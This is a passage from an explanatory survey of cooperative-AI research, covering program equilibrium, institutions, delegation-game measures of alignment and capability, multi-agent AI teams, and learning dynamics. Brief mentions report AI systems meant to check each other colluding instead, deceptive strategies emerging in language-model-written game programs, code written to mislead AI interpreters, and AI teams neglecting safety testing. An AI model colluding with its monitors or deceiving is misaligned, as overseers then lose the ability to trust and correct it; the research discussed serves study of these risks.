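The copy test is fragile because both sides must submit identical text, and the two funds' programs would probably differ, if only because they serve different towns. Andrew Critch and colleagues studied a more tolerant program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

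When DupocBot meets itself, each copy seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate nonetheless, for the following reason:

- If there is a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, each copy will find it and cooperate.
- The proof system can establish this fact about the two programs. In other words, it can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate.
- By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
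- The copies therefore find a proof that they cooperate, as long as the length limit is high enough, and so they cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if DupocBot's proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so nobody can exploit it. They restated this theory in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

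Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. When two copies of the program meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so it runs for about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy that choice. In the book swap, a program that always defected against this one would receive a book only 1% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.015 instead of 1.

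Real agents' code is seldom simple enough for proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that judge what an opponent's code is likely to do. They could handle programs written in different ways, but they could also be wrong, and an opponent might write code to mislead them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

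Agents may also have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which might be only that both come from the same company. Their model is the same as Tennenholtz's when programs have complete information, and reduces to the ordinary game when they have none. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibria could support more cooperation when programs knew more about each other. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population where successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude instead.

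Researchers do not agree on which ability program equilibrium belongs under. Dafoe and colleagues mention it under understanding, while Duclaux and colleagues call the programs commitment devices. Program equilibrium requires both understanding and commitment, because a program must work out what its opponent will do, and its owner must be unable to replace it after the opponent has read it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the owners may have to talk before they choose their programs. Someone must also guarantee that each program runs the same code that its opponent read.

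### Conventions, norms and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" broadly, for any set of rules that structures behaviour, and return to the Prisoner's Dilemma to show what institutions can do, such as making the game repeat. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that tit for tat is not a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium of the repeated game, although Dafoe and colleagues describe it as one. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, following the strategy is best after every possible history, even one that includes a mistake.

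Suppose the first agent in the book swap keeps its book once by mistake. Under tit for tat, the agents then take turns cheating each other, and the second agent gets 1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and so on. If it forgave the mistake, it would get 1 every round. Forgiving is better whenever the chance of another round is above one third, which is also when tit for tat can sustain cooperation. A selfish agent would therefore not carry out the punishment that is supposed to deter cheating.

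*Grim trigger* cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever. It does not have this flaw, because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. It sustains cooperation above the same threshold of one third, but a single mistake ends it permanently. Cooperation that depends on repetition can also be fragile in larger groups. In a model reported by Conitzer and Oesterheld, news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one.

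A sanction can work even in a single round. If an agent is fined more than the 0.5 it gains by keeping its book, sending is the better choice whatever its partner does. Other sanctions apply only to an agent that lets down a cooperative partner. Suppose other traders' disapproval lowers an agent's payoff by 1 if it keeps its book when its partner sends one. Taking a book for nothing is then worth 0.5, less than the 1 from a completed swap. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, in which an agent does best to send its book if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same.

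This second kind of sanction resembles social norms as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes them. She argues that norms turn mixed-motive games into coordination games, but only for people who expect enough others to comply and who believe others think they should comply too. A *convention* needs only the expectation that others will comply, because nobody is tempted to break it. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver doesn't want to drive on the right.

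Many writers ignore this distinction. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, a news item from City St George's, University of London, describes an experiment with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a list. Both earned a reward if they picked the same name and a penalty if they did not. The title calls the results "social norms", but a researcher quoted in the text calls them "conventions". "Conventions" is the better word because an agent that picked a different name would only have lost its reward.

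"Norm" also has an older meaning in computer science. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz treated norms as constraints that designers build into agents in advance, so that the agents' actions fit together without negotiation. The delivery robots' rule of pulling in to the wall would be a norm in this sense but not in Bicchieri's, because the robots have no expectations about each other. If one designer programs all the robots, the rule will hold until the designer changes it. If rival companies own them, each has a reason to remove the rule, so whether it lasts depends on what stops them.

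Economists disagree about institutions for much the same reason. Douglass North defined institutions as the rules of the game that people create, and then asked how people behave under those rules. Others, as Shepsle (2016) explains in *The Rules of the Game*, treat the rules as part of a larger equilibrium, so that a rule exists only as long as people find it worth upholding. Avner Greif's definition, which Dafoe and colleagues draw on, includes beliefs and norms as well as rules.

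Suppose a trading platform bans agents from lying about their goods but never punishes anyone. A researcher who follows North might take the ban as given and predict honest listings. A researcher who holds the equilibrium view would first ask who has a reason to enforce the ban, and would predict lies. The dispute is therefore about more than labels. Hodgson (2015) argues in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, so researchers could agree to call the ban an institution and still disagree about whether it will work.

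They would then need to state each time whether code, punishment or mutual expectation keeps a rule in force. Kingston and Caballero, who have studied how institutions change, warn that inconsistent use of "norms", "formal rules" and "institutions" makes research hard to compare. What keeps a rule in force may also change. People who share files online may at first follow a norm of refusing to share with those who give nothing back. If the network's developers later write a program that slows downloads for such users, the rule no longer depends on anyone's disapproval.

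### Are institutions a fourth ability?

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell offer a way to test the list. As Dafoe and colleagues summarise their argument, rational parties fail to cooperate only if they lack information or cannot commit themselves.

Suppose two companies dispute a bill for $100, and going to court would cost each of them $10. If both think the claimant has an even chance of winning, the claimant expects to gain $40 from a trial and the other company expects to lose $60. Both would prefer any settlement between those amounts. They might still go to court for either of the reasons that Fearon and Powell give:

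- **Information:** the claimant thinks its chance of winning is 80%. It will then accept no less than $70, while the other company will still pay no more than $60.
- **Commitment:** the claimant would have to drop the case today in return for a payment next month, and the other company cannot bind itself to pay.

One possible exception is a dispute over something that the parties cannot divide. If the companies both want the same web domain and cannot pay each other for it, they could still toss a coin and save the cost of a trial. Powell argues that such cases are also commitment problems, because the loser may not accept the result.

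Cooperation can fail because agents lack information, which understanding and communication remedy, or because they lack the ability to commit. Institutions have no separate cause of failure to remedy. Kate Larson's course slides at the University of Waterloo similarly define institutions as social infrastructure that "reinforces understanding, communication and commitment".

Familiar institutions do each of these things. Public ratings help buyers understand sellers, and courts make promises binding. Second-price auctions make honest communication serve each bidder's own interest. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid therefore decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it.

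A fine still depends on commitment, even though it can end a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that understand nothing, exchange no messages and make no promises. Someone has to impose the fine, and the agents have to expect that, so the commitment problem moves from the players to the enforcer. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that enforcing norms often creates a new temptation to free-ride. If punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off, everyone would rather leave it to someone else.

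Baumann also tested a planning agent that gave two learning agents extra rewards and penalties, chosen by predicting how each agent would adjust its policy at the next step of learning. The agents began by cooperating a quarter of the time. They learned to cooperate when the planner was active and to defect when it was absent. When Baumann switched the planner off after 4,000 rounds, cooperation lasted in some games and not in others. One would expect it to last in a Stag Hunt, where agents that expect mutual cooperation have no reason to defect, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent again gains by defecting once the extra rewards and penalties stop.

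Fearon and Powell's claim fits AI agents less well than it fits the companies. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters know all the payoffs and neither wants to break a promise, yet they may still settle for hares. The claim covers this case only if "information" includes knowing what the other player intends. It also applies only to rational parties. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, many agents in large teams did nothing, and a lack of information or binding promises does not obviously explain why. A theory of such agents must also include failures that happen because an agent does not work out what to do or does not act on it.

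The same experiments show why researchers should keep institutions in their vocabulary. Small teams did better once they had a lead agent, even one that could only give advice. The lead changed how the team divided its roles but not the other agents' abilities. Fearon has suggested that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

"Ability" is therefore a good word for understanding, communication and commitment, which an agent can take from one group to another. Commitment, however, often depends on outside devices too. An institution belongs to a group, but an agent can be skilled at proposing rules, recognising those already in force, following them and helping to enforce them. An agent may be good at some of these and bad at others, so a single score for "institutions" would hide the differences that matter most to an experimenter.

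## Can failures of alignment and failures of cooperation be measured together?

Two agents may understand each other, communicate well and keep their commitments, yet still fail their principals because they have the wrong goals. Dafoe and colleagues mostly leave this "vertical" problem to alignment researchers and focus their own field on "horizontal" problems between principals. They regard the case where alignment succeeds, so that an agent and its principal have a pure common interest, as an edge case among cooperation problems. Nor do they make controlling the agent when alignment fails a main concern of their field. They add that alignment researchers pay relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment.

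This division of labour makes some bad outcomes hard to diagnose. In Anthropic's book market, the agents knew little about their principals' tastes, so they could make trades that seemed good to the agents but left people with books they didn't want. A researcher who took the agents' preferences as given would count those trades as successes.

Sourbut and colleagues put both problems into one model, the *delegation game*. Only the agents act, and each has exactly one principal. The agents' choices determine two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals. The model separates *control*, the vertical problem between an agent and its principal, from *cooperation*, the horizontal problem among agents. Each is divided into alignment (whether the parties want the same things) and capability (how well they can get what they want).

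### Two cars and two routes

In the example that Sourbut and colleagues use, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 or 2 respectively if the other car takes the same route. The passengers have different tastes:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
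|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it, with an average of 3. The best possible average is 4, when they take different routes. Sourbut and colleagues also define an *ideal* welfare, the average if every player could have its favourite outcome at once. For the cars this is 6, which they cannot reach because they cannot both be alone on the autobahn. For the passengers, the best possible and ideal averages are both 5, because they have the same favourite outcome.

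Better cooperation alone might not get the passengers there. Cars that cooperate perfectly by their own standards will split up, but those standards don't determine which car takes the beachfront. If the second car takes it, the passengers average only 3.

Better alignment alone might not be enough either. Suppose each car had exactly its passenger's preferences but chose its route independently. If the first car takes the autobahn and the second takes the beachfront, both passengers get 3. This is an equilibrium because neither car can do better by switching alone, but both passengers would gain if the cars swapped routes.

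### What the measures must satisfy

Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements for any measures of alignment and capability:

- The four measures are independent, so that any combination of values is possible.
- An agent and its principal are perfectly aligned only if they have identical preferences, and perfectly misaligned only if they have opposite ones. A group is perfectly aligned only if all its members have identical preferences.
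- Agents with perfect capabilities achieve the best average for themselves. If they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, they achieve it for the principals too.
- If a group is perfectly aligned, its best average equals its ideal average.
- Rewriting the payoffs in a way that leaves preferences unchanged does not change the measures.

The last requirement is necessary because payoffs have no natural unit. An agent with payoffs of 1 and 2 behaves like one with payoffs of 10 and 20. To compare two players, Sourbut and colleagues put the players' payoffs on a common scale. In their experiments, they subtract a player's mean payoff over all outcomes from each payoff, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. This divisor is the *magnitude* of the player's preferences.

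### The two individual measures

*Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. After both sets of payoffs are rescaled, the distance between them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each outcome. This distance ranges from 0 (identical preferences) to 2 (opposite preferences), and individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance. It is 0.24 for the first car, whose favourite outcome differs from its passenger's, and 0.90 for the second, which nearly shares its passenger's preferences.

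*Individual capability* is how well an agent responds to what the others do, on a scale from its worst available payoff (0) to its best (1). If one car takes the autobahn, the other gets a payoff of 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beachfront. Joining scores 1, taking the beachfront scores 0, and choosing by coin toss scores 0.5.

Taken literally, this makes cooperation look like incompetence. A car that takes the beachfront scores 0, even though it raises the cars' average from 3 to 4. An agent that sends its book in the Prisoner's Dilemma also scores 0. Researchers therefore need to see how an agent plays both when it acts alone and when it works with others.

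### Collective capability

*Collective capability* measures how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieve. For agents with perfect individual capability, the calculation is:

(average the agents can be relied on to reach − average in the worst equilibrium) ÷ (best average − average in the worst equilibrium)

The worst equilibrium for the cars gives 3 and the best average is 4. If both cars always take the autobahn, their collective capability is (3 − 3) ÷ (4 − 3) = 0. If they always split up, it is 1. If they split up on half their trips, they average 3.5 and score 0.5. For agents that make mistakes, the first subtraction uses the worst outcome that mistakes of that size could cause, which may be lower.

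Adding the same bonus to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not this measure. However, the measure combines the effects of communication, commitment and institutions into a single number, so a low score does not show which of them is missing. The measure is also undefined if the worst equilibrium is already the best outcome, because the second subtraction then gives 0.

It also doesn't show how well the principals do. Suppose the cars split up on half their trips and both take the autobahn on the rest. The passengers average 3.75 if the first car takes the beachfront whenever the cars split up, but only 2.75 if the second car does.

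### Collective alignment

*Collective alignment* measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. For the book swap, the calculation starts by subtracting the mean payoff of 0.5. Each agent's preferences then have a magnitude of √2.5, or about 1.58:

| | Both send | Only the first sends | Only the second sends | Neither sends |
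|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, after subtracting the mean | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First agent, rescaled | 0.32 | −0.63 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| Second agent, rescaled | 0.32 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.32 |
| Group | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

The group's row is the average of the two rows above it, because the agents' preferences have equal magnitudes. If the magnitudes differed, the agent with stronger preferences would count for more. The first agent's row differs from the group's by 0.63 in each of the two middle columns, so its distance from the group is √(0.63² + 0.63²), or about 0.89. The second agent's distance is the same. Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance, or 0.11.

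The same method gives these values for other games, with Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs for Chicken and the Stag Hunt:

| Game | Collective alignment | Best average | Average in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (book swap) | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| Two cars | 0.35 | 4 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.37 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 0.92 | 100 | 2 |

In the Traveller's Dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, but if the numbers differ, the owner who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If both name 100, either could gain by naming 99 instead. The same incentive exists at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Their collective alignment is high because their payoffs never differ by more than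 4, yet each gets 2 when both could have had 100. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that agents can have nearly perfect collective alignment, and perfect control by their principals, and still end up close to the worst possible outcome.

Collective alignment limits the gap between the ideal average and the best average available. If collective alignment is close to 1, some outcome must come close to giving everyone their favourite result, relative to how strong their preferences are. The agents still have to reach that outcome, so collective alignment doesn't show how likely they are to cooperate.

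The measure also depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose the first agent in the book swap could also start a fire that would make both agents lose 100, whatever the second agent does. It would never do so, and the only equilibrium is still for both to keep their books. But because both agents strongly prefer to avoid a fire, their collective alignment rises from 0.11 to 0.99. Sourbut and colleagues count every outcome because they want to keep alignment separate from capability, and which outcomes are likely depends on the agents' capabilities. As a result, two researchers can get very different values for the same dilemma if they list different options.

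### How much can the principals lose?

The main theorem in the paper limits the principals' *welfare regret*, the difference between their best possible average and the average they actually get. With *n* principals, the regret is at most the sum of four terms:

| Source of loss | Term |
|---|---|
| Agents want something different from their principals | (4*K* ÷ *n*) × the sum, over all principals, of preference magnitude × (1 − individual alignment) |
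| Agents make individual mistakes | *r* × (average in the worst equilibrium − worst average that mistakes could lead to) |
| Agents fail to cooperate | *r* × (1 − collective capability) × (best average − average in the worst equilibrium) |
| Agents give principals the wrong weights | A remainder, *R* |

*K* is a constant that depends on how the researcher measures distance, and *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. Suppose that in the book swap both agents want exactly what their principals want and make no mistakes, but cannot cooperate at all. The third term is then 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 1, and the other three are 0. The principals get 0 instead of 1, so their loss of 1 equals the limit.

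For the cars, the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful. When both take the autobahn, the terms add up to about 3.9, even with the smallest *K* that works. The passengers lose 2.5 and could not lose more than 3.5 in any outcome. Most of the 3.9 comes from the first term, which assumes misalignment does as much damage as possible. The theorem is more informative when agents are well aligned.

The second term can be large even if every mistake is small. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every equilibrium is ideal, yet slightly imperfect agents can settle close to the worst possible outcome.

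### Perfect agents and an imperfect result

Sourbut (2024), in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, reports that the project's researchers could prove only that perfect alignment and perfect cooperation guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no principal could gain without another losing. When the project began, they had expected these conditions to guarantee the best average outcome for the principals. That stronger guarantee also requires *calibration*, which means that the agents give the principals the same relative weights as the researcher's measure of welfare does.

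Suppose two agents have to decide whose principal gets a garage's only morning appointment. It is worth 10 to the first principal and 4 to the second. Each agent wants its own principal to have it, so both are perfectly aligned. But the first agent's payoff is 1 if its principal gets the appointment, and the second agent's is 4. If the agents cooperate perfectly by maximising the sum of their own payoffs, they give it to the second principal. The principals then average 2, instead of the 5 they would average if the first principal got it.

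Measuring individual alignment cannot reveal this, because rescaling removes all information about how strongly each player feels. The fifth requirement was meant to remove that information, but as a result the third holds only with the extra condition. Calibration doesn't matter if all the agents have identical preferences, since there is then nothing to trade off. Otherwise someone has to decide, outside the model, how to compare one person's 10 with another person's 4.

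### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on computer-generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. The researchers concluded that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, and attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment capped the principals' welfare even when the other measures were nearly perfect. Games with up to 1,000 outcomes showed the same overall pattern, but the theorem's limits were looser.

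These results check the mathematics but reveal little about real agents. No agent learned or chose anything; the researchers set the capability values, found the outcomes consistent with them, and averaged the principals' payoffs. The payoffs were also random, so they may not resemble those in markets or on roads.

In practice, researchers don't have complete payoff tables, so Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. A sample of outcomes with everyone's payoffs is enough to compare preferences, but judging capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, and a sample from agents of fixed ability may never include those outcomes.

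The proposed method for measuring capability requires payoffs that are never negative and observations of the agents both alone and together, and even then it gives only an upper limit. For collective capability, that limit is the lowest average payoff observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest. Two cars with no collective capability might produce averages anywhere from 3 to 4, which gives a limit of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If they took the autobahn together every time, an observer would see only averages of 3 and calculate a limit of 1, although the true value is 0. An observer using this method could therefore easily mistake consistent failure for success.

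### Choices that change the numbers

Researchers using these measures must choose how to define distance. In a worked example, Sourbut and colleagues use the largest difference at any single outcome, rather than the square root of the summed squares, to simplify the arithmetic. This changes the first car's individual alignment from 0.24 to 0.33 and the second car's from 0.90 to 0.83. The simpler distance also breaks one of their requirements, because it can class two players as perfectly misaligned when their preferences are not exact opposites. A published alignment value of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure and list of outcomes produced it.

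They also chose average payoff as the measure of welfare, although they expect their concepts to work with other measures. The model covers a single round with a fixed set of players. To apply it to agents that meet repeatedly, a researcher would have to treat each complete plan for all the rounds as one choice, and the number of outcomes would soon become unmanageable.

### When the principals act too

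People do make choices in real delegation, starting with what they tell their agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies when a person does best by being honest with their own agent. The most a person can gain by misleading the agent is the difference between the best it could achieve after any description and what it achieves after an honest one. Honesty is therefore best exactly when an honest description already leads the agent to make the best move the person could steer it towards.

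Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer and the best bid is $50, but a safety rule makes the buyer's agent bid only 40% of the value it is told. The agent bids $40 if the buyer is honest, but the buyer can get it to bid $50 by claiming that the item is worth $125. Dube tested language models from five providers under a cap like this and found that users of every model could gain by exaggerating.

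This complicates measuring individual alignment. If a researcher takes the buyer's instructions as the buyer's true preferences, the agent will seem to underbid even when it bids what the buyer wants. Some people also keep part of the decision for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares agents that negotiate on a person's behalf with AI advisers and coaches that leave the person in charge. Sourbut and colleagues' model covers only agents that negotiate on a person's behalf.

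### More than one agent, or more than one principal

An agent may also work for another agent. If a travel assistant hires a booking agent, the booking agent works directly for the assistant and ultimately for the traveller. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) tracks both relationships, and defines the loss from delegation by the welfare of the person at the top of the chain. The distinction matters because small errors can add up. If individual alignment is 0.9 at each link and every error points the same way, the alignment between the person and the last agent is about 0.8 after two links and 0.16 after ten.

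When an AI system has several principals, the vertical problem becomes partly horizontal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a system's principal might be its user, its designer, the company that runs it or someone it affects. A shopping assistant could be well aligned with the shop that provides it and badly aligned with the customer, so it would have at least two alignment scores. Sourbut suggests treating a group as one principal if its members form a fairly coherent coalition, but a shop and its customers often do not.

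Many agents can also share one task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

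With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

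On the sepsis task, the main reason seems to be that nobody in the team took responsibility for the whole program. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the gap on the news task less well. Reviewing one another's code did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

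This failure does not clearly belong under any one of the four measures. The agents shared a goal, so their collective alignment was presumably high. The model's individual alignment seemed high too, because when it worked alone it struck the balance that Srinivasan and colleagues treat as the right one. That leaves collective capability, but the teams did not do worse at everything, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. Sourbut and colleagues' measures are independent in the sense that any combination of values can occur. But the same model made a different trade-off in a team than it did alone, so a developer who measures an agent's alignment alone cannot assume that it will stay the same in a group.

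## Can evolutionary theory and machine learning share one mathematics?

Sourbut and colleagues set their agents' abilities by hand, so their model does not describe how agents start or stop cooperating. Biologists model how behaviours spread through a population by natural selection, while machine learning researchers train agents and observe what they learn. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) propose describing both kinds of change with the same equations. The Cooperative AI Foundation had listed the paper as forthcoming from its grant to Wolfram Barfuss. Its fourteen authors include biologists, mathematicians and engineers, as well as Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who helped write the 2020 call for a unified theory.

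### Understand first or improve first

Barfuss and colleagues compare multi-agent reinforcement learning with *complex systems science*, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Evolutionary game theory is one of that field's main tools.

| | Complex systems science | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of aims | Understand cooperation, then improve it | Improve cooperation, then understand it |
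| Environments | Simple, with few variables | Rich, with many variables |
| Cooperation | An action that agents can simply choose | Behaviour that agents have to learn |
| Signs of a good result | Much cooperation from a simple, plausible mechanism | High total welfare from a method that works at scale and in new situations |
| Main tools | Equations | Algorithms and simulations |
| Strengths | Easy to explain, cheap to compute | Copes with varied agents and large environments |

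The book swap belongs in the first column. Sending the book is one of two listed actions, and a line of algebra shows when tit for tat can sustain cooperation, but not how an agent might discover tit for tat. The game Cleanup belongs in the second column. Its agents have to learn for themselves that cleaning helps the group, and nobody has a formula that predicts when they will.

Barfuss and colleagues see weaknesses in both complex systems models and simulations of learning agents. The models often leave out foresight and reasoning about others. Many of them assume that agents copy whoever is most successful, which makes sense only if all agents want the same things and can see how well the others are doing. The simulations avoid these assumptions, but they need a lot of computing power, are highly random and are hard to interpret.

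### One step of learning

Their proposed bridge is *collective reinforcement learning dynamics*, which replaces a learning algorithm with an equation for how an agent's choices change on average. In one version, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of its learning signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of action *a* = old probability of *a* × exp(*η* × *δ*(*a*)) ÷ *Z*

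The learning signal *δ*(*a*) is how much better or worse action *a* turns out than the agent expected, averaged over everything that the other agents and the environment might do. It includes both the immediate reward and the value of the situation that the action leads to. The learning rate *η* sets the size of each step, and *Z* rescales the probabilities. If the environment has several states, the agent has separate action probabilities for each one.

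Suppose both agents in a one-off book swap start with a 50% chance of sending their books, and the learning rate is 1:

| | Send the book | Keep the book |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average payoff against this partner | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Learning signal (payoff minus the expected 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exponential of the signal | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Old probability × exponential | 0.39 | 0.64 |
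| New probability (divided by 1.03) | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Each agent's chance of sending the book therefore falls to about 38%. Keeping the book is better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, so each further step multiplies the odds of sending it by about 0.61. The chance is 27% after two steps, 8% after five and below 1% after ten. Game theory already predicts that the agents will end up defecting, but the equation also shows how they get there and how fast.

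### The same equation in biology

Evolutionary biologists use the *replicator equation* for a large population in which individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the equation is:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff)

With the book swap's payoffs, a population that starts with 50% cooperators has about 38% after one unit of time, the same as the learning agents. The match is exact because the difference in payoffs is always 0.5. In games where the difference changes as the partner changes, the two calculations agree closely only if the learning rate is small.

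In this comparison, a whole population corresponds to a single agent, and the share of animals that cooperate corresponds to that agent's probability of cooperating. Two learning agents therefore correspond to two populations that evolve in response to each other.

Economists made this connection long before Barfuss and colleagues. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a learning model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had developed in the 1950s. In a simple version of such a model, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent moves the probability of its latest action towards 1 by a fraction equal to the payoff. To fit the book swap to this scale, let a free book be worth 1, a completed swap 0.75, no swap 0.25 and a lost book 0. If both agents have a 50% chance of sending, four outcomes are equally likely for the first agent:

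- It completes a swap, and its chance of sending rises to 87.5%.
- It sends its book and gets nothing, and its chance stays at 50%.
- Neither agent sends, and its chance falls to 37.5%.
- It gets a free book, and its chance falls to 0.

The average of these is 43.75%, a fall of 6.25 percentage points. The replicator equation gives the same figure: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.375 − 0.625) = −0.0625. A single agent may move a long way in either direction, but if every step is tiny, good and bad luck largely cancel out before its behaviour changes much. Börgers and Sarin proved that their learning model converges to the replicator equation as the steps become small and frequent enough to make time continuous. In the working-paper version, they also consider learning models that do not meet the conditions for this result. The replicator equation then describes only part of the change, alongside a second effect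 called probability matching, a tendency to choose an option about as often as it pays off.

The shared mathematics has given machine learning a new tool, and it has also helped to correct a result in biology. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a learning process that gives a population information about its surroundings. It measures the inefficiency of this process by *regret*, a term borrowed from learning theory, which here means how far a lineage that is still adapting falls behind one that already has the information. The geneticist Motoo Kimura had related information to the cost of selection in 1961, but McGee and colleagues found his model inconsistent with experiments on the bacterium *E. coli*. Their own limits, based on regret, held in experiments.

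### A public good that can collapse

Barfuss and colleagues demonstrate their approach with two agents that share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, the agents play a public goods game, and each one that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at that step. After a collapse, each agent gets a payoff of −5 per step until the environment recovers. The chance of recovery is 1% per step, so a collapse lasts 100 steps on average.

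The Barfuss lab has published software, pyCRLD, for this kind of environment. In its *Ecological Public Good* example, two agents can each contribute 5 to a pot that grows by 20% before they share it equally. Each gains 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it loses 2 and the other gains 3. Without the danger of collapse, this would be an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

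The danger makes the agents' *discount factor* important, which is the weight an agent gives to each step relative to the one before. Suppose an agent's partner always contributes. Defecting once gains the agent 2 if the environment survives, which has a 90% chance, so the average gain is 1.8. If the environment collapses, the agent loses 6 per step compared with continued cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expected loss from collapse is about 1.2, so defecting is better. At 0.9, the expected loss is about 5.5, so contributing is better. The two choices are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.67.

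Contributing achieves less if the partner always defects, because the environment is then likely to collapse soon anyway. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore both be stable over a range of discount factors. Barfuss and colleagues found this range by running their equations from 250 random starting points at each discount factor. Below 0.7, the agents always ended up defecting, and above 0.85, they always ended up cooperating. In between, the result depended on where they started.

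Machine learning researchers typically report how well agents do as training goes on, which could hide several features of this example:

- **Two outcomes behind one average.** Average cooperation rises smoothly between 0.7 and 0.85, as if the agents were gradually becoming more cooperative. In fact, individual runs go to one extreme or the other, and only the proportions change.
- **False convergence.** Two runs that started almost on the boundary between the outcomes seemed to have settled after about 180 steps. They stayed put for over 200 more, then went to very different outcomes. A researcher who stopped training at step 300 would have reported a stable result that was neither.
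- **Slow learning near a tipping point.** With a discount factor of about 0.75, learning took roughly twice as long as with a low one and ten times as long as with a high one. Unusually slow learning might therefore warn that a small change could tip the agents from one outcome to the other.
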